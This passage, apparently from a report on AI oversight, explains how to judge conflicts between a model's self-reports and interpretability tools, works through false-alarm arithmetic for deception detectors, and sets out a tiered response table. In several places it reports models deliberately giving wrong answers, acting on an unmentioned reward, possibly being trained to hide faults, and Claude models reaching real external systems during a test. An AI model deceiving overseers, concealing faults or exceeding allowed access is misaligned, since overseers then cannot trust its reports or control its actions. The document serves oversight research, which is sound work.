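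False reports that cluster on safety-relevant topics are more worrying than the same number spread evenly, because they could hide the faults that matter most. But safety training can also produce such a cluster when the model is concealing nothing. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which the model is given a multiple-choice question about viruses and told that a correct answer will help the user make a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer and then said it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. A count of false answers would include these, even though the model had told the user what it was doing.

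A disagreement is stronger evidence when the explainer's claim survives a causal test, because that rules out an invented cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's description of the activations, and used the difference between the two versions to alter the activations. Odd answers became much more common, and a random alteration had less effect. This supports the claim that the unmentioned reward influenced the answer, but not that the model was hiding it. A wrong self-report can be sincere, as it probably was for many of the shoppers who denied that the stockings' position had affected their choice.

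The remaining feature is timing. If a conflict appears after training that rewarded clean reports, the training may have taught the model to stop reporting a fault it still has, as happened with the shortcuts in Google's accidental experiment. Alternatively, the training may have removed the fault, and an explainer built for the old version may be wrongly detecting it in the new one. Behavioural tests on both versions can help show which explanation is right. If the bad behaviour is as common as before and only the reports have changed, the overseer should stop relying on the reports.

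Counting how many of these five features a conflict has would be a mistake, because one harmless cause could produce three of them. If a model simply had a habit of denying anything harmful, the resulting conflicts would recur under rewording, appear to serve the model's interests and cluster on safety topics. A causal test and a comparison of behaviour before and after training add more evidence, since a habit of denial wouldn't affect the results of either.

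### How many alarms are real

Suppose an overseer checks 100,000 transcripts, and 100 of them contain a hidden fault. An alarm rule catches 80% of the faults and misfires on 2% of the other transcripts. It raises 80 real alarms and 1,998 false ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are real. Sound transcripts are so common that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

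The overseer then runs a follow-up test on the 2,078 transcripts. It detects 90% of the real faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest. If its errors are independent of the first rule's, 72 real alarms and about 100 false ones remain, and the share of real ones rises to about 42%. In terms of odds, the calculation is

(100 / 99,900) × (0.80 / 0.02) × (0.90 / 0.05) ≈ 0.72,

and odds of 0.72 correspond to a probability of 42%.

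The gain depends heavily on the follow-up test being independent of the first. If the follow-up repeated the first alarm half the time, 76 real alarms and about 1,049 false ones would remain, so only about 7% of the remaining alarms would be real.

Given these figures, it seems reasonable to scale the effort put into a response to the chance that the alarm is real. The last row of the table assumes that a causal intervention has the same error rates as the follow-up test and that its errors are also independent.

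| Response | Transcripts that reach this step | Share with a real fault | What the overseer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 100,000 | 0.1% | Records the self-report, the explainer's account and the version of the model |
| Retest | 2,078 | About 4% | Rewords the question and uses a different kind of explainer |
| Intervene | About 172 | About 42% | Changes the suspected cause in the input or the activations and reruns the model |
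| Escalate to people | About 70 | About 93% | Asks experts to examine the case and decide whether to restrict or retrain the model |

Logging also lets the overseer track the overall alarm rate. A rule that misfires on 2% of sound transcripts should raise about 20 false alarms per 1,000. If a new version of the model produces 60, either the model has changed or the explainer no longer suits it, and the overseer should find out which before examining the alarms one by one.

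The steps also miss real faults. The first rule misses 20 of the 100, the retest wrongly clears another 8, and the intervention wrongly clears about 7. The overseer should therefore keep the cases that a later test cleared and reopen them if similar ones appear. If the first rule checks only for internal conflict, it may never flag faults like the Fanatic's, so some behavioural tests should run on transcripts that raised no alarm.

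Real detectors may do worse than the one in the example. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe in *Telling FIBS* flagged a median of 40% of the lies across the eight models. With that hit rate, only about 2% of first alarms would be real. Published hit rates can also be too high. Cooney and colleagues repeated an earlier probe study that had reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. They found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it reduced the hit rate to 73.2%.

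Smith and colleagues argue that developers need evidence that a detector works before they take disruptive steps based on its output, such as pausing a deployment. Collecting this evidence requires clear examples of strategic deception, which they say researchers lack. Developers can still use a detector with uncertain error rates to choose which transcripts to retest, since a mistake there wastes little effort. The case for restricting a model should rest mainly on evidence from interventions and from the model's behaviour.

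The harm a fault could do matters as much as its probability. If people reviewed all 2,078 first alarms, they would find one real fault for every 26 reviews. That much reviewing would be excessive for catching flattery but might be reasonable for catching sabotage of a power grid, where missing a fault is far worse than doing 26 reviews.

When a model has already done something dangerous, the overseer should first cut off its access, without waiting for the retest. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) recounts cases from 2026 in which Anthropic's evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error let the models reach other organisations' real systems. Analyses of the models' internals gave weak evidence that some of their statements were more confident than their internal state, or inconsistent with it. Whether the models believed they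 were in a simulation matters for deciding how to retrain them, but not for deciding whether to cut off their access.
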